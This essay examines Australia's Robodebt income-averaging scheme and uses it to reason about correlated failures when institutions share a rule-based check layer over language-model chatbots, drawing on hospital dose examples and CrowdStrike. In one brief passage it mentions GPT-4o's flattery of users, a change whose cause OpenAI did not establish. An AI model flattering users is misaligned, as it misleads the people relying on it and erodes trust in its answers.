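Deanna Amato earned $24,811 from a café in the 2011–12 tax year and began studying full-time in February 2012, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Statement of Agreed Facts* (2019). Spread evenly over the year, her earnings come to about $954 a fortnight. The government applied that average to March through June, when she was receiving a student benefit, and claimed she owed $2,754. It wrote to an address she had left years earlier, and she learned of the debt only when it took her tax refund of $1,709.87. After she sued, officials asked her employer and bank what she had actually earned. Victoria Legal Aid's *Explainer* (2019) says the debt then fell to $1.48.

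Amato's case involved an official as well as a computer. The official phoned twice, left messages and then applied the average, as the department's written instructions required. Human involvement is often proposed as a safeguard for automated systems, but here it did little to vary the errors because every official followed the same instructions.

Averaging gives the right income for each fortnight only if a person earns the same amount every fortnight. Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher, analysed government data for the Royal Commission and summarised the results in an article on Austaxpolicy. Among benefit recipients with earnings, fewer than 3% of those on youth payments had stable incomes over the year. The share was highest among parents, at 5–10%. The assumption of stable income was therefore false for at least nine in ten recipients with earnings, though the rule did not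 produce a debt for all of them.

The exact number of people wrongly pursued is hard to determine. *Debt by design* (Whiteford, 2021) counts nearly 687,000 reviews that ended in a debt between 2016 and 2019, and reports that nearly 70% of debts involved averaging, so probably about 480,000 did. The government refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off $1.751 billion in debts. The 381,000 excludes people who had not yet paid anything, but probably includes some who owed part of what the government claimed.

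Robodebt's errors were correlated across people rather than institutions, since only one agency used the rule. An official who judges each file separately will make mistakes in both directions, whereas the averaging rule made the same mistake whenever someone had worked for part of the year and claimed benefits for the rest. Some of the harm was irreversible. The Royal Commission knew of a number of people who died by suicide after the scheme raised debts against them.

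### Five years of warnings

In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet in March 2015 did not mention averaging and stated that the way officials assessed income would not change. The Royal Commission, in a passage quoted in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, calculated that if the full scheme had the same results as a 2015 pilot, 60% of reviews would produce debts that were probably inaccurate.

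The government launched the full online system in September 2016 and was soon sending 20,000 notices a week. By January 2017 the press was reporting many demonstrably wrong debts. Between April and September, Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard appeals, ruled five times that annual income alone could not establish a debt for a shorter period. When the tribunal overturned a debt on these grounds, the department reassessed that case but kept applying its rule to everyone else. The tribunal did not publish such decisions, which made them easier to ignore.

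The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, examined the scheme's rules in early 2017 and concluded that they accurately reflected the law. Officials had given the Ombudsman the 2014 legal advice with a false explanation of why it no longer applied. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one official had intentionally misled colleagues while the Cabinet proposal was being prepared, and that another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It found no corrupt conduct by four other people whom the Royal Commission had referred.

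In August 2018 a law firm told the department in draft advice that averaging was not permissible, but the department never had the advice finalised. The Solicitor-General, the government's most senior legal adviser, reached much the same conclusion in September 2019. On 19 November the government stopped raising debts based on averages alone, nearly three years after the press coverage and about five years after the first legal warning.

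How readable the system was depended on the person. A lawyer who knew the rule could see the problem quickly, but Cabinet members who read the proposal could not. Most recipients could not see it either, because the debt notices did not explain the calculation.

### When a shared rule makes joint failure more likely

A deterministic rule gives the same result whenever the relevant facts are the same. If many institutions use the same rule, any error in it will affect them all. Whether that leaves them worse off depends partly on how often their language models already fail together.

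Suppose ten hospitals use different chatbots to answer staff questions about drug doses, and each chatbot is wrong on 4% of questions. The hospitals then adopt one set of rules that overrides the chatbots and is wrong on only 0.1% of questions.

| | All ten wrong, without the rules | All ten wrong, with the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots err independently | About 1 in 100 trillion | 1 in 1,000 |
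| Chatbots share errors on 1% of questions | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |

The rules create a shared failure that hardly existed before in the first row, but make joint failure ten times rarer in the second. Exam results suggest that real models are closer to the second row, which is a reason to use a logic layer even if all the hospitals share it. But all ten hospitals would then also share every remaining error, so their staff could not discover these errors by comparing answers.

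The calculation assumes that the rules determine the answer. A check that can only block answers is less dangerous in this respect, because it cannot make wrong answers reach all ten hospitals more often. For that to happen, all ten chatbots would have to produce a wrong answer and the check would have to approve every one. But the check can block correct answers in every hospital at once. The CrowdStrike outage was closer to this kind of failure, since software meant to protect the computers stopped them from working.

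Many hybrids fall between these two designs. Amazon's checks, for example, can return a violated rule to the chatbot so that it rewrites its answer. If the rule is wrong, the chatbot can replace a correct answer with a wrong one, and the same error can occur for every customer who uses that rule. Errors in a shared translation model or solver could have the same effect, even if each customer had written its own rules correctly.

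### Why explicit faults are easier to repair

The best argument for explicit rules is that people can find and prove a fault in them. CrowdStrike published its full analysis 18 days after the outage and traced the crash to one missing input. Its engineers supplied the missing value and made the sensor check the length of the input list before reading from it. They also wrote a check that compares the number of fields and values for every pattern type, and confirmed that no other type had the same mismatch.

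That last step is difficult with a language model. In its accounts of GPT-4o's flattery, for example, OpenAI never established which change had caused it. Engineers can test a new model for flattery on many prompts, but they cannot inspect a list of its rules to confirm that none rewards flattery.

Robodebt's rule was even easier to prove wrong. One person's payslips could show that it got their income wrong, and simple arithmetic shows that the error affects anyone with uneven earnings. If a language model had assessed each file separately, the department could have dismissed every wrong debt as an isolated mistake, and its critics would have needed statistics to show a pattern.

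Identifying the people the rule had harmed still took a lot of work. Whiteford notes that in 2019 the department told the Senate that the number of people whose income it had averaged "was not readily available". After the court case, the government had to have more than 500,000 debts recalculated by hand. An explicit rule makes a fault easier to explain, but an institution also needs a record of each case where it applied the rule.

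### Conditions for a safer logic layer

Institutions could make a common failure less likely by writing their own rules from their own documents, so that a drafting mistake affects only one of them. This works best where policies differ, as with shops' refund terms. Where all institutions must apply the same law, separate teams may misread the same ambiguous clause, just as separately written programs tend to fail on the same inputs. Small teams may also write worse rules than a well-funded central one. Where the law is shared, a single published set of rules that outsiders can test might be the better choice, provided institutions do not all install a new version at once.

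CrowdStrike now releases pattern files in stages and lets customers choose when to install them. If the company had first sent the July file to 1% of the machines it eventually affected, and had noticed the crashes before continuing, about 85,000 machines would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. Staging is less useful when harm appears slowly or nobody acts on it. The Australian government ran a pilot of Robodebt and then a limited release to about 1,000 people, and expanded it anyway.

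The default when a check is inconclusive also matters. A sensor that ignored any pattern it could not read would have left the computer running with slightly less protection. In Robodebt, the department treated the average as sufficient proof of a debt if it heard nothing from a person, although only about 40% of people in the 2015 pilots had made contact. It would have been safer to raise no debt without evidence of fortnightly earnings.

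When a hospital chatbot's check fails, the safe response is usually to pass the question to a pharmacist. But if ten hospitals share the check and it breaks, all ten will need pharmacists at the same time. They would have to keep enough staff for that, which would reduce the savings from using the chatbot.

Finally, someone outside the institution must be able to examine a rule and get it changed. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the government make the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions available to independent experts, and consider giving a public body the power to monitor and audit them. Neither recommendation mentions a power to suspend a rule while it is disputed. With such a power, Carney's five rulings in 2017 could have triggered a suspension more than two years before the scheme ended.
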